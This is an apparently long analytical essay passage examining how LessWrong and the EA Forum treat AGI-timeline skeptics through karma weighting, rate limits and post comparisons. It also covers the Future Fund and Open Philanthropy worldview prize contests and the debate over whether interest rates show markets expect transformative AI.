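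The exchange ended badly. Bouchard felt that Chappell had answered a claim the post never made, since most of the post was about poor intellectual habits. He asked Chappell to admit the mistake, but Chappell stood by his comment and asked whether he could mute the thread. Chappell's earlier question did clarify what they disagreed about, but he defended the principle without addressing Bouchard's probability.

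### What fair judgement would look like

If the field judges skeptics on their arguments, a careful skeptic should get substantive replies, and believers should sometimes have to improve their own case. One exchange from May 2026 partly fits. Schubert (2026) argued in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that a preference for solid evidence might no longer favour long timelines. In the comments, a supporter pointed to the revenue of the AI company Anthropic. Bouchard, a skeptic, answered that it had grown 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion, and that six more years at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times today's world economy. So the trend alone could not show that AGI was coming. The supporter then supplied the missing premise that language models become more like AGI as they become more useful, and added that revenue near $10 trillion would be strong evidence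 even if growth later stopped. Bouchard offered a $20 charity bet on the next year's revenue. But another user called one of the comments "impressively daft", and Bouchard reported that the forum's team had limited how often Bouchard could reply.

If the field judges skeptics on their arguments, good objections should also spread. Bouchard complained in December 2025 that the community had mostly ignored work by the philosopher Toby Ord on the limits of current training methods. Eight weeks later, Wiblin recorded a podcast episode on AI timelines whose sources include four of Ord's analyses.

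Believers who overreach should be criticized too. Yudkowsky, who expects AGI to be catastrophic, thought the title *AI 2027* sacrificed credibility for short-term attention, and its authors replied that they would probably have changed it if he had told them in time. Skeptics deserve the same criticism when their reasoning is motivated. The magazine The Argument mocked analyses that amount to "I hate AI, therefore it is not going to be economically impactful".

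A field that weighs arguments well should forecast well. The journalist Dylan Matthews thinks the alignment field has, and in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) he calls the predictions that Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made for 2025 "very, very accurate". If funders pay for alignment work as a precaution, they should be able to say how low the probability of near-term AGI would have to fall before they spent the money elsewhere.

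If skeptics are judged on their arguments, an objection should be received equally well whoever makes it, which is the most demanding prediction of this view. Ord helped found effective altruism, so the attention his analyses received shows that the community will listen to evidence against short timelines from one of its own. Its response to the same evidence from an outsider would be a harder test.

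## How LessWrong and the EA Forum treat skeptical posts

In autumn 2025, Toby Ord and Yarrow Bouchard each argued on the EA Forum that scaling up current AI training was running into limits. Ord's post scored 170, and Bouchard's, published 17 days later, scored 8. The gap may reflect users' preference for listening to an insider like Ord over an outspoken critic like Bouchard, but Ord may also have written the better post. Interpreting the gap requires knowing how LessWrong and the EA Forum produce their scores.

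### How votes decide what people see

Both sites give more weight to experienced users' votes. According to LessWrong's guide, *Vote strength*, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point from a user with no karma and 2 points from a user with 1,000. A strong vote, which users cast by holding the button down, is worth more. On the EA Forum, a new user's strong vote adds 2 points and a high-karma user's adds 8, according to a commenter on *Poll*, an April 2025 vote on whether to keep the weighting.

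Suppose 60 experienced users think AGI is near, 40 newcomers doubt it, and everyone upvotes posts they agree with and downvotes the rest. If all votes counted equally, a skeptical post would score −20. With weighted ordinary votes it would score −80, and if everyone voted strongly it would score −400. The experienced users are 60% of the voters but have 75% of the ordinary voting power and 86% of the strong voting power.

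This only happens if experienced users lean further towards short timelines than newcomers do. If 60% of each group believed in short timelines, believers would hold 60% of the voting power with or without the weights. *Revisiting the karma system*, an EA Forum post, argues that experienced users do lean further towards the community's beliefs, because the most active users are probably the most committed. Their heavier votes would then amplify any groupthink.

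One user recalls in the discussion of *Vote strength* that LessWrong introduced vote weights partly to stop waves of new users from swamping the site's culture. A commenter in *Vote power should scale with karma* says the weights help make moderation sustainable, and usually agrees when voters push a post below zero. Another user objects in *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* that insiders can have up to 16 times an outsider's voting power. One proposal in the April 2025 poll would let at most a third of the votes on each side count as strong when the site decides whether to hide something. Three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 points would then remove 13 points instead of 24.

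Karma affects who sees a post as well as how good it looks. A LessWrong moderator writes in *What's with all the bans recently?* that voting and front-page sorting both do a lot to filter out weak material. *Forum karma overrates some posts* explains that EA Forum readers can also make posts on chosen topics more or less prominent for themselves. A post that loses karma in its first few hours may therefore drop out of view before sympathetic readers find it.

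Users can mark a comment as wrong without lowering its karma, since agreement votes are separate and do not affect sorting. In practice, agreement may still influence karma votes. A LessWrong user complained that readers see a negative agreement score and then downvote the comment as well. On the EA Forum, a user called Linch defended the community's views on AGI, then asked people to upvote the comment only if they would have done so while neutral on the question, evidently expecting some to vote for their own side.

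### Limits on newcomers and unpopular users

LessWrong restricts how often users with low karma can write. Under the rules of January 2025, which the moderator Raemon explains in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, users with less than 5 karma could write three comments a day and two posts a week. Those at −1 or below could write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. Further limits depended on the net score of a user's last 20 posts and comments. The EA Forum adopted the same automatic limits.

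The limits based on recent scores could restrict people whose comments were usually well received. If someone's last 18 comments scored 2 points each, two more at −19 would bring their total to −2. LessWrong later applied the harsher limits only to users with negative karma, to avoid restricting the wrong people.

In the discussion attached to the announcement, *pro tips for commenting on LessWrong*, one user reported that a single strong downvote on each of a few replies could trigger a limit. Raemon agreed that the system probably shouldn't have limited this user. He also conceded that voters may reject a correct technical claim because they don't understand it, and saw no easy fix, since cranks make technical-looking claims too. He told people who think they lose karma for disagreeing with the consensus that this happens sometimes but usually isn't quite what is going on, though he gave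 no figures.

A comment limit is harder on a lone skeptic than on the people replying, because the skeptic has to answer many people. Bouchard wrote nine replies under a single post in April 2025, which would have taken nine days at one comment a day. In May 2026, Bouchard reported being under a comment limit on the EA Forum.

New users who write about AI must also meet the site's higher standard for that subject, and Raemon suggests that those who get downvoted ask questions in a thread for beginners. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* says the team wanted the process to be "inspectably fair", and a public moderation page now lists rate limits. But the moderator who wrote about the bans thinks the site owes explanations to established users and mostly not to new ones. A newcomer whose skeptical post fails may therefore never learn whether the moderators objected to its reasoning or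 had seen the argument too often.

### Eight posts compared

The most successful skeptical post on these forums is *A Bear Case*, which Thane Ruthenis published on LessWrong in March 2025. Ruthenis expected AI to keep improving but thought no known method would reach AGI. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) examined reinforcement learning, the training behind reasoning models. Ord estimated that raising a typical test score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more computation if the model thinks for longer when answering, but 10,000 times more if the company extends this training. If so, further progress through training would become very expensive, and timelines to AGI should lengthen.

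Bouchard made broader claims in three posts from 2025. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* listed more than a dozen reasons for doubt, including weak results on puzzles that people find easy and little visible effect on productivity. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* said there was "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argued that current systems learn far too slowly to be generally intelligent. Bouchard also criticised a survey in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) and wrote the post about the AI bubble that Chappell answered.

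The table also includes one post by Ruthenis about the danger of AGI, to show how the same writer did on a subject closer to the field's main concern. The LessWrong figures are from April 2025. The EA Forum comment counts are minimums, and a dash marks missing information.

| Post | Date | Claim | Score | Comments | Notable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis, "Humanity vs. AGI" (LessWrong) | 16 Dec 2023 | A conflict with AGI won't look like one to humanity | 190 | 34 | – |
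| *A Bear Case* (LessWrong) | 5 Mar 2025 | No known method is enough for AGI | 352 | 155 | – |
| Bouchard, January 2030 (EA Forum) | 6 Apr 2025 | AGI will not exist or be imminent in 2030 | 35 | 25 | Steven Byrnes, Ben West |
| Bouchard, AGI by 2032 (EA Forum) | 16 Oct 2025 | Essentially no chance of AGI within seven years | 24 | – | – |
| Ord (EA Forum) | 22 Oct 2025 | Reinforcement learning scales poorly | 170 | 10 | Wei Dai |
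| Bouchard, scaling (EA Forum) | 8 Nov 2025 | Scaling won't fix slow learning | 8 | – | – |
| Bouchard, survey flaw (EA Forum) | 14 Nov 2025 | A survey's slowest scenario assumes too much progress | 39 | 14 | Connacher Murphy, a survey author |
| Bouchard, AI bubble (EA Forum) | 5 Dec 2025 | A crash should prompt soul-searching | 39 | 42 | Richard Yetter Chappell |

Posts skeptical of AI capabilities can do well on both sites. *A Bear Case* scored higher than any of the other 19 entries on Ruthenis's page, where the median score was about 50. Ord's essay also did well enough on LessWrong to be included in the site's podcast of popular posts, which requires at least 125 karma or selection by the moderators. The EA Forum later published the rest of Ord's series and hosted a discussion with him.

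High-scoring posts don't always draw much argument. None of the ten comments under Ord's post disputes the calculations. Most discuss a complaint by Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, that people with philosophical training should be solving philosophical problems in AI safety instead of studying scaling. Bouchard defended the analysis and blamed confirmation bias for the lack of similar work by others. Ord did say that his essays on scaling drew some pushback, which helped lead him to the next one. Bouchard's post about January 2030 got a fifth of the score but far more debate about the evidence.

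None of these posts argues for short timelines, but the replies under Bouchard's allow a rough comparison between the two sides. Under the January 2030 post, 11 comments by its three most persistent critics averaged 9.5 points, while Bouchard's nine averaged 2.9. Skepticism alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, because other skeptics scored well. The user titotal, who warned against relying too heavily on a graph of rapid progress, got 16 points, and Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who doubts that today's kind of model will scale to AGI, got 10. Bouchard's replies may have scored lower partly because many came deep in long exchanges, where fewer people read them.

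### Bouchard's account of the EA Forum

Bouchard describes posting there as "thankless" and "deeply unpleasant". Bouchard says that people dismiss and downvote criticism and accuse critics of bad faith, and that the community has almost no equivalent of peer review.

About eight hours after the survey post appeared, the user tobycrisford noted that it was getting "significant downvotes" and asked voters to explain why. He thought they might object to the phrase "major flaw", but called it bad behaviour to silently downvote someone for finding a genuine problem. Another user, David Mathers, asked people not to downvote the post for being a bit abrasive and going against the consensus, and said that Bouchard had changed his mind quite a lot. The post eventually reached 39 points, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised how it presented the result. It is unclear how the post would have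 done without these appeals, and few critics can count on other users to defend them.

The scores overall are better than the account suggests. All five of Bouchard's posts in the table finished above zero, as did every comment by Bouchard under the three posts with available comment scores, though a positive total can still hide many downvotes.

In the discussion of the AI bubble, Bouchard compared preparing for AGI to preparing for an alien invasion. The user Mjreard called the comparison bad faith and argued that physicists know enough about space travel to consider an invasion very unlikely, but nobody knows the limits of AI progress. The reply was substantive, though the accusation was unnecessary, and it scored 9 points against 1 for Bouchard's comparison. Two days later, Bouchard posted a comment that was also harsh but still scored 3 points. In it, Bouchard wrote that LessWrong exists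 to disable people's "critical faculties" and compared the site's influence on effective altruism to that of the QAnon conspiracy theory.

Bouchard is right that neither site has anything like formal peer review, though commenters sometimes do some of a reviewer's work. Under the January 2030 post, Ben West challenged the claim that AI was not improving faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. He pointed to a measure of AI progress that doubles about four times in the same period. Bouchard admitted not having thought the comparison through, rewrote the paragraph in a comment and added a footnote to the post. When another user, calebp, doubted that most AI experts were skeptical of scaling, Bouchard cited a survey that calebp had never seen. Both sides gained from the exchange, but nobody on a forum has to answer a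 good objection or correct a mistake.

Bouchard would like organisations to pay outside experts to review their research, perhaps through a project called The Unjournal. In reply to the broader charge of poor scholarship, Mathers said that leading philosophy journals had severely scrutinised the case for betting on small chances of enormous benefits. But that work can't show how likely AGI is.

Byrnes had a much better experience in person. At an effective altruism conference in early 2025, he spoke to a couple of dozen alignment researchers, and nearly all wanted to know why he doubted that current models would lead to AGI, so much so that the question became annoying. Most quickly offered substantive counterarguments, though many retreated to the weaker claim that current models would reach AGI with the help of future inventions. Some newcomers had apparently never considered that these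 models might fall short. Byrnes also noticed that people who said there was a 10% or 20% chance that AGI would need a different kind of AI spent most of their time talking as if that chance were zero. This is one person's report, and the researchers were talking to a colleague who agreed that AGI would come eventually.

### View, tone, quality or standing

Ruthenis and Ord scored well, so hostility to capability skepticism can't by itself explain the scores. Voters may still have punished the strength of Bouchard's view. Ruthenis was "not fully committed" to the prediction and expected that everyone would probably die within a year of somebody building AGI. Ord's conclusion also left the case for safety work intact. Bouchard gave AGI almost no chance of arriving soon and thought the community had largely wasted its efforts to prepare. Readers may be more open to doubts about when AGI will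 arrive than to an attack on what they are doing with their careers.

Tone probably mattered, as Mathers and tobycrisford suspected. One critic of the January 2030 post called its paragraph about an insular community "unnecessarily hostile". But tone doesn't explain the differences in score among Bouchard's own posts. His emotional post about the AI bubble, which included the line "Somebody stop this car!", scored 39, while his more technical post about scaling scored 8.

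Quality plausibly explains much of Ord's advantage. Ord had worked out something that, as far as he knew, nobody outside the AI companies had published. Bouchard's January 2030 post was a list that at first had few sources, and Bouchard called the one about 2032 a rough draft. The most popular reply to the bubble post, with 38 points, partly agreed with Bouchard about timelines but found the evidence too weak for such confidence. Voters who simply disliked long timelines would be unlikely to reward that reply.

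An author's standing may have helped too, since readers are more likely to open an essay by someone they respect. But it doesn't guarantee a high score. Ruthenis had more than 6,500 karma, and entries on the same page scored from 8 to 352. In the comparison between Ord and Bouchard, quality and standing are the hardest factors to separate, because Ord had more of both.

### What a controlled test would look like

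Researchers could write pairs of posts that match in length, tone, confidence and standard of evidence, with one arguing that AGI is near and the other that it is far off. They would randomly put a respected or an unknown name on each post, hide the existing scores, and ask regular users to rate its quality separately from their agreement with it. If users rated the skeptical posts lower under both names, they would be penalizing the view. If they rated posts by unknown writers lower whatever the conclusion, the author's standing would be affecting their ratings. Running this secretly on a live forum would deceive its users, so it would be better to recruit volunteers to use a private copy.

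No published study appears to have compared the scores of skeptical posts with those of comparable posts by believers. Scores also vary too much for a handful of posts to show whether skeptical ones are penalized. The scores of the 20 entries on Ruthenis's page have a standard deviation of about 82 points. If other posts vary as much, a study would need roughly 270 skeptical posts and 270 comparable posts by believers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point penalty.

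The forums could run an easier test on their own records. Where users vote separately on karma and agreement, staff could count how often someone who disagrees with a comment also downvotes it. If those who disagreed were more likely to downvote comments arguing that AGI is far away than equally careful comments arguing that it is near, skeptics would have good evidence of a double standard.

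## Prize contests that paid for challenges to funders' views

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. The contest promised skeptics the attention of people who controlled a budget. Nick Beckstead, who announced it, said that "all of this AI stuff" might be "a misguided sideshow" and that learning this would lead the fund to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. He also wanted to test the common claim that experts could easily explain what was wrong with speculation about AGI but couldn't be bothered to.

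The Fund published three probabilities, which were Beckstead's own, and said how far an entrant had to move them. It defined the arrival of AGI as the point when AI had changed the world as much as programs that could do any human job for $25 an hour would change it.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | Wins $500,000 | Wins $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | Moving it to 10% or 45% | Moving it below 3% or above 75% |
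| AGI by 2100 | 60% | Moving it to 30% | – |
| Extinction or a similar disaster from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | Moving it to 7% or 35% | Moving it below 3% or above 75% |

Two of the three claims were about timelines, so capability skeptics had a real chance of winning money. The thresholds slightly favoured them. Lowering the estimated probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 10% took evidence about 2.3 times as likely if AGI comes later than if it comes by 2043, while raising it to 45% took evidence about 3.3 times as likely if AGI comes by 2043. For the $1.5 million prizes, the ratios were about 8 for lowering the estimate and 12 for raising it.

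The Fund promised the largest prizes only if somebody persuaded it. It also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and the same for a standard critique of its position. It guaranteed at least $195,000 in prizes, with $50,000 for each of the three most informative entries and $15,000 for each of at least three more.

Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. So Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, would choose a panel of superforecasters as a second jury. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the Fund had refused it, the entrant would get at least $200,000. One such award was available for each of the three claims. Beckstead conceded that superforecasters had a proven record only on short-term questions and described them as a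 "lay jury".

The jury was a good idea, but it would review only entries that had attracted many upvotes or nominations, and the Fund itself did not plan to read everything or explain its decisions. Neither might therefore read a skeptic's post that drew little attention on the EA Forum. One commenter on the Future Fund's announcement noted that half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy contest had received almost no karma, and that Open Philanthropy might have missed them if it had not promised to read every entry.

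### Paying people to disagree

The contest paid entrants for changing the Fund's estimates, which gave them a reason to overstate their case. An entrant who thought the chance of AGI by 2043 was 15% could win half a million dollars only by persuading the Fund that it was 10%. Charlie Dougherty compared this to the bias of journals that prefer new claims to confirmations of old ones. Another commenter argued that the Fund should also pay for arguments that made an estimate firmer. A funder that no longer expects to revise its 20% estimate can reasonably spend more of its money now, so a better argument for the same estimate may still change what it does. The organisers answered that they wanted simple rules, and that seeing the best opposing arguments would do most to firm up their views. People who agreed with the Fund could also compete for the standard reference prize.

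Nuño Sempere disliked the thresholds. If two essays each moved the Fund halfway to a threshold, he argued, either nobody would win or only the second essay would. Someone who had found evidence on both sides would also do best to publish only the evidence for one side. Sempere preferred that the Fund pay for every shift in proportion to its size.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small shifts are worth much less than they seem. If a funder divides its budget between early and late AGI according to how likely it thinks each is, a shift of one percentage point moves 1% of the budget, and each dollar moved does about 1% more good. A ten-point shift moves ten times as much money, and the gain per dollar is about ten times as large, so it is worth roughly a hundred times more. Sempere accepted that large shifts might be far more valuable but still thought that paying for information would be harder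 to game. Cotton-Barratt's argument explains why the Fund wanted big changes, but it doesn't solve the problem of entrants hiding half the evidence.

Others doubted that the silent experts would enter. A user called nostalgebraist pointed out that Open Philanthropy had already paid outside experts to review its reports on AI. Three academic economists reviewed the final version of Tom Davidson's report on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, and two of them thought such growth very unlikely. One, Dietrich Vollrath, put the probability at "Like 0% low". Holden Karnofsky nevertheless wrote that the process of examination had left him more confident in the broader thesis that this could be the most important century. That might reasonably have discouraged an economist from spending a month on a contest entry. The reviews apparently changed little, though Davidson replied that he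 had published a response to each one and that the reviewers had also praised the work.

The entries tended not to be skeptical of AI capabilities. Of the top five on LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page, two argue for short timelines, two question the danger, and one discusses how to defend against AGI that has escaped control. AI researcher Katja Grace's counterarguments to the case for AI risk scored 385, and a post by a user called porby on why strong AI was coming soon scored 344. The prize money clearly prompted some work, since porby later said the post would almost certainly not exist without a financial incentive.

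FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, said the prizes would very probably never be paid. On the EA Forum, *Question just to double-check* had asked Karnofsky whether Open Philanthropy could take over. Somebody else asked why the contest mattered more than the Fund's other broken commitments. Nobody ever found out whether $1.5 million would have brought in experts who thought the subject silly, or whether the superforecasters would have overruled the Fund.

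### The replacement contest

Jason Schukraft, who organised the contest at Open Philanthropy, announced it on 21 November 2022 in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022). He promised a smaller competition than the Future Fund's so that entrants' work would not go to waste. It opened in March 2023, closed on 31 May, and accepted anything first published since the day the Future Fund announced its prize.

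Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, gave entrants a choice of two questions: the probability of AGI by 2043, or the probability that, if AGI arrived by 2070, losing control of an AGI system would cause an existential catastrophe. The contest used a strict standard for AGI, here called transformative AGI: AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. In a footnote to the definition, the organisers wrote that their real interest was "the potential existential threat", which suggests that the second question mattered more to them.

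Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, one or two judges first checked whether each essay was a good-faith entry, without knowing who had written it. Among other things, the essay had to show that the writer had read and critically engaged with the relevant academic literature, so an outsider with a good objection could fail. The judges then picked at least 24 finalists and chose the six winners from them. They scored each essay from 0 to 10 on how far it changed a judge's beliefs (67% of the total) and on how well it clarified the concepts involved (33%).

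An essay could therefore win without being very persuasive. One that scored 3 for changing beliefs and 9 for clarity would get 5.0 overall, beating a more persuasive but muddled essay that scored 6 and 2, which would get 4.7.

This time all the judges were Open Philanthropy employees or contractors, and they stayed anonymous so that nobody could tailor an entry to one judge's opinions. Their estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, asked for a broader panel and said that a foundation would ordinarily choose mostly independent experts. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and acknowledged that the judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. But the contest was meant to update Open Philanthropy's own thinking, which outsiders would find harder to represent.

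Another commenter agreed with Schukraft, because an essay doesn't help the funder if it wins over an outsider with arguments the funder finds unconvincing. Thorstad answered that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling may not be the ones that *are* compelling. Thorstad seems to have the stronger argument, if only because the Future Fund had already designed a contest in which it would judge entries against its own beliefs and someone else would then look for good ones it had wrongly rejected.

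### Who won

The contest drew 135 entries, or about $1,700 in prize money per entry. That is not much for weeks of research, and people had already complained that good losing entries in past contests earned nothing. The funding site Manifund tried to reduce this problem by letting entrants sell investors a share of any winnings in advance.

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners, who shared $225,000.

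| Winner | Prize | Mainly doubts | Target of the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Timelines | Transformative AI within 30 years, which financial markets do not expect |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Danger | The idea that human evolution is evidence for a sudden, hard-to-control leap in AI abilities |
| David Wheaton | $37,500 | Danger | The fear that AI will, by default, learn to feign good behaviour in training |
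| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Danger | High estimates of AI takeover, set against the record of comparable events |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | Danger | The fear that AI trained to imitate people would threaten humanity's survival |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Danger | High estimates of catastrophe that ignore uncertainty about each step |

Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament on existential risks. This was more than any essay received. Schukraft called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

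Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay giving transformative AGI by 2043 a probability under 1%, noticed that five of the six winning essays were about risk. He had expected three winners for each question, but when he reread the rules he found no such promise. He inferred that the judges were more interested in arguments about safety, or more persuaded by them, and said people who wrote about timelines would have liked to know that.

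There may have been few timelines winners because relatively few entries were about timelines. If half of the 135 entries had been about timelines and the judges had chosen without regard to topic, there would have been an 11% chance of at most one timelines winner. The EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) page lists 19 entries, of which only about five concern timelines, judging by their titles. If that share held for all 135, the chance would rise to about half. But the forum's list is small and self-selected, and Open Philanthropy did not say how many people answered each question, so Sanders's suspicion could still be right.

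The two highest-scoring entries on that page both gave reasons to expect AGI later. Geoffrey Miller's, on how a moral backlash might slow AI down, had 145 points and Sanders's had 98. Neither won, but Wheaton's essay did with 54. At least the judges weren't simply following karma, which would have been a worse failing. Still, no winner mainly argued that current methods lack something essential. The one winning essay on timelines used interest rates as evidence.

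### What the judges left unsaid

When a commenter asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that the organisation had no single view. He said the entries had not collectively moved even the judges' opinions "a ton". He added that nobody should be surprised that the winners were more skeptical of AI risk than the judges, since the contest had asked for the best challenges.

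This is a reasonable defence of the choice of winners. A funder can pay for a strong objection and still reject it. According to the announcement, the judges liked some entries for arguing crisply for conclusions the judges did not share. But changes in belief were supposed to count for two-thirds of the score. Another commenter then asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind in one of the ways the contest had listed, and got no answer in the discussion.

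Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, expected most of the effort on both sides to go to waste because readers did not know which points the judges had found useful, which had only sharpened a disagreement and which they had rejected. Miller asked for feedback on his losing essay, even in private. A skeptic who lost could not tell whether the judges had found a mistake, thought the point too familiar or just preferred the other question.

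Michael Cohen had suggested a remedy in November 2022, before winning a third prize. Anonymous reviewers would send their reviews to the authors, who would reply, and the reviewers could then revise their verdicts. This would have taken the judges more time, especially with 135 entries, but they could have done it for the 24 finalists.

Others complained that the contest had been too kind to skeptics. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, had looked briefly at three or four of the winning essays when they first appeared and thought them either "methodologically doomed" or very weak evidence. He worried that Open Philanthropy's high status would lead people to defer to its choices and put the essays on reading lists despite the disclaimers. Another commenter was upset that the funder seemed to be growing less worried just as the problem became urgent.

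Stein-Perlman did not explain most of his criticisms, but he did explain his objection to Bates's essay, which combined forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds. This method gives a lot of weight to very low estimates. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is about 26%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Stein-Perlman thought the essay should have reported the ordinary average, which was 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, defended the method but faulted the essay for treating forecasts of each step as independent. Informed readers therefore disagreed even about what was wrong with a winning essay. A paragraph from the judges on each winner would have helped with both Stein-Perlman's worry and Mowshowitz's.

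### After 2023

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a later account of which beliefs or grants the contest changed. In a discussion about hiring, Schukraft repeated that the organization had no house view on timelines and said his team might periodically survey senior staff about such questions. Surveying them before and after the contest would have shown whether the essays had any effect.

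No major funder in the field seems to have run a similar contest between 2024 and 2026. The nearest equivalents are smaller and have different aims. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $20,000 for short essays, mainly to find a research collaborator (Dwarkesh, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*). One question asks what was missing from the argument that timelines would be longer because progress would slow as reinforcement learning became more expensive. A skeptic could enter, but the question assumes that this argument failed. *Manifund Essay Prize* (Austin, 2026) offers $500 prizes and lists "short timelines to AGI" among the reasons to expect a large influx of money.

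Bets have partly taken the place of prizes. After the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* came out in 2025, its authors invited skeptics to bet against them and soon confirmed two wagers. In one, Diego Basch will win $100 if AI has not met their definition of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028, and will pay $100 if it has. Unlike a contest entrant, Basch can win without persuading the other side. The authors said that most of the bets they were offered depended on whether AI would rapidly accelerate its own development in 2027 or 2028, and that making the same bet repeatedly would get boring.

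## Two contest essays on AGI timelines and the replies to them

Forum readers did most of the public reviewing of the contest entries. Two essays on timelines drew long replies, some from well-known alignment researchers. One argued that financial markets do not expect AGI soon, and it won a first prize. The other, which won no prize, multiplied ten probabilities together and got 0.4%.

### Why AGI should raise interest rates

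*AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, starts from the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), which holds that the price of a bond or share already reflects all public information about it. Anyone who spots an overpriced bond can profit by betting against it, which pushes the price down until no easy profit is left. The price may still be wrong, but nobody can reliably tell in which direction.

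The essay applies this to the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be far richer or dead in ten years. They therefore lend less, and borrowers must offer a higher rate. The prospect of AI that makes everyone rich should thus push real rates up, and so should the prospect of AI that kills everyone. If so, rates would show whether investors expect transformative AI even if they disagree about its dangers.

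Economists express the reasoning in a formula:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth rate of the economy, and ρ (rho) is impatience, which includes the chance of dying before spending one's savings. Sigma (σ) is how much people dislike having plenty in some years and little in others. The essay sets ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Ordinary growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%, and explosive growth of 30% a year gives 31%.

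The risk of extinction raises interest rates through ρ. If there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, and incomes otherwise stay the same, someone who borrows $10 at zero interest will repay only $5 on average. Borrowing is therefore a bargain until the interest rate reaches 100%.

Actual rates were far below these levels. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and no real rate in the essay's data had passed 5%. In 2021 the UK sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%, so its buyers accepted a loss after inflation.

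These examples assume that people know what is coming, and uncertainty makes the effect much smaller. Suppose a lender making a 20-year loan sees a 20% chance that money will be almost worthless by the end. The lender needs 25% more back to compensate, which adds only about 1.1 percentage points to the annual rate. Chow and colleagues built a fuller model, in which transformative AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year.

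| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Because many other things move interest rates, a rise of half a point would be easy to miss. The model also predicts a real rate of 2.8% with no AI, well above the actual 1.6%. The essay is therefore good evidence that investors in 2022 did not expect transformative AI within five or ten years. It is much weaker evidence about whether they shared the Future Fund's estimate of a 20% chance by 2043.

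Chow and colleagues argue that either transformative AI is further off than many in the field think or markets are badly wrong. If markets are wrong, they say, people with short timelines should bet on rising interest rates. If long-term rates rose by three percentage points, a fund holding long-term US real bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and someone who had bet against it would make a large profit.

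### Whether markets know anything about AGI

Zvi Mowshowitz thought markets were wrong. He wrote a rebuttal, *On AI and interest rates*, and when the essay won, he said he still stood by his rebuttal almost word for word. He told Schukraft that he could not see what the essay offered beyond the observation that interest rates do not reflect the possibility of transformative AI.

One commenter on the essay argued that prices reflect only what traders have thought about, and doubted that anyone reading a trading firm's internal messages would find a word about AGI and interest rates. Others replied that traders have a large incentive to look for probabilities they are ignoring. That incentive may be weaker than it sounds. Some people at the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong, but according to another commenter, the firm doesn't make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off.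 An employee who wanted to make such a bet would have to leave and find someone willing to put up hundreds of millions of dollars.

Readers also argued about whether the COVID-19 pandemic showed that the community can see things before markets do. US share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020. One reader recalled that nearly everyone they knew was worried well before then, and pointed to a 26 January warning on the EA Forum. Another thought the community had beaten the market by only a few days. This reader had taken part in a forecasting tournament among rationalists in mid-January, and only one participant thought the virus would probably kill more than 10,000 people.

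Daniel Eth objected that the conclusion was already obvious. If markets expected AGI, he wrote, AI shares would cost far more and analysts would at least sometimes give AGI as the reason. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah had similarly said in January 2023 that people who already knew "AGI soon" was an unpopular view had learned nothing new. The essay's defenders answered that the best-informed traders set market prices, rather than the majority, because they have the most to gain. In 1954, for example, the share prices of lithium producers rose 461% after the first public news of hydrogen bomb tests, although the use of lithium in the bombs was secret.

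Shah asked what would stop everybody else from betting the other way. Another participant, who had invested in AI shares, added that even investors with $1 trillion could buy only a small part of the relevant industries, while a larger group would happily sell to them. This answers the lithium example well, because a few informed traders can move the price of a small mining company, but the market for government debt is far larger. One author then stood by the original reply "110%", and Shah asked why he bothered to engage on the EA Forum when people answered something he had not written.

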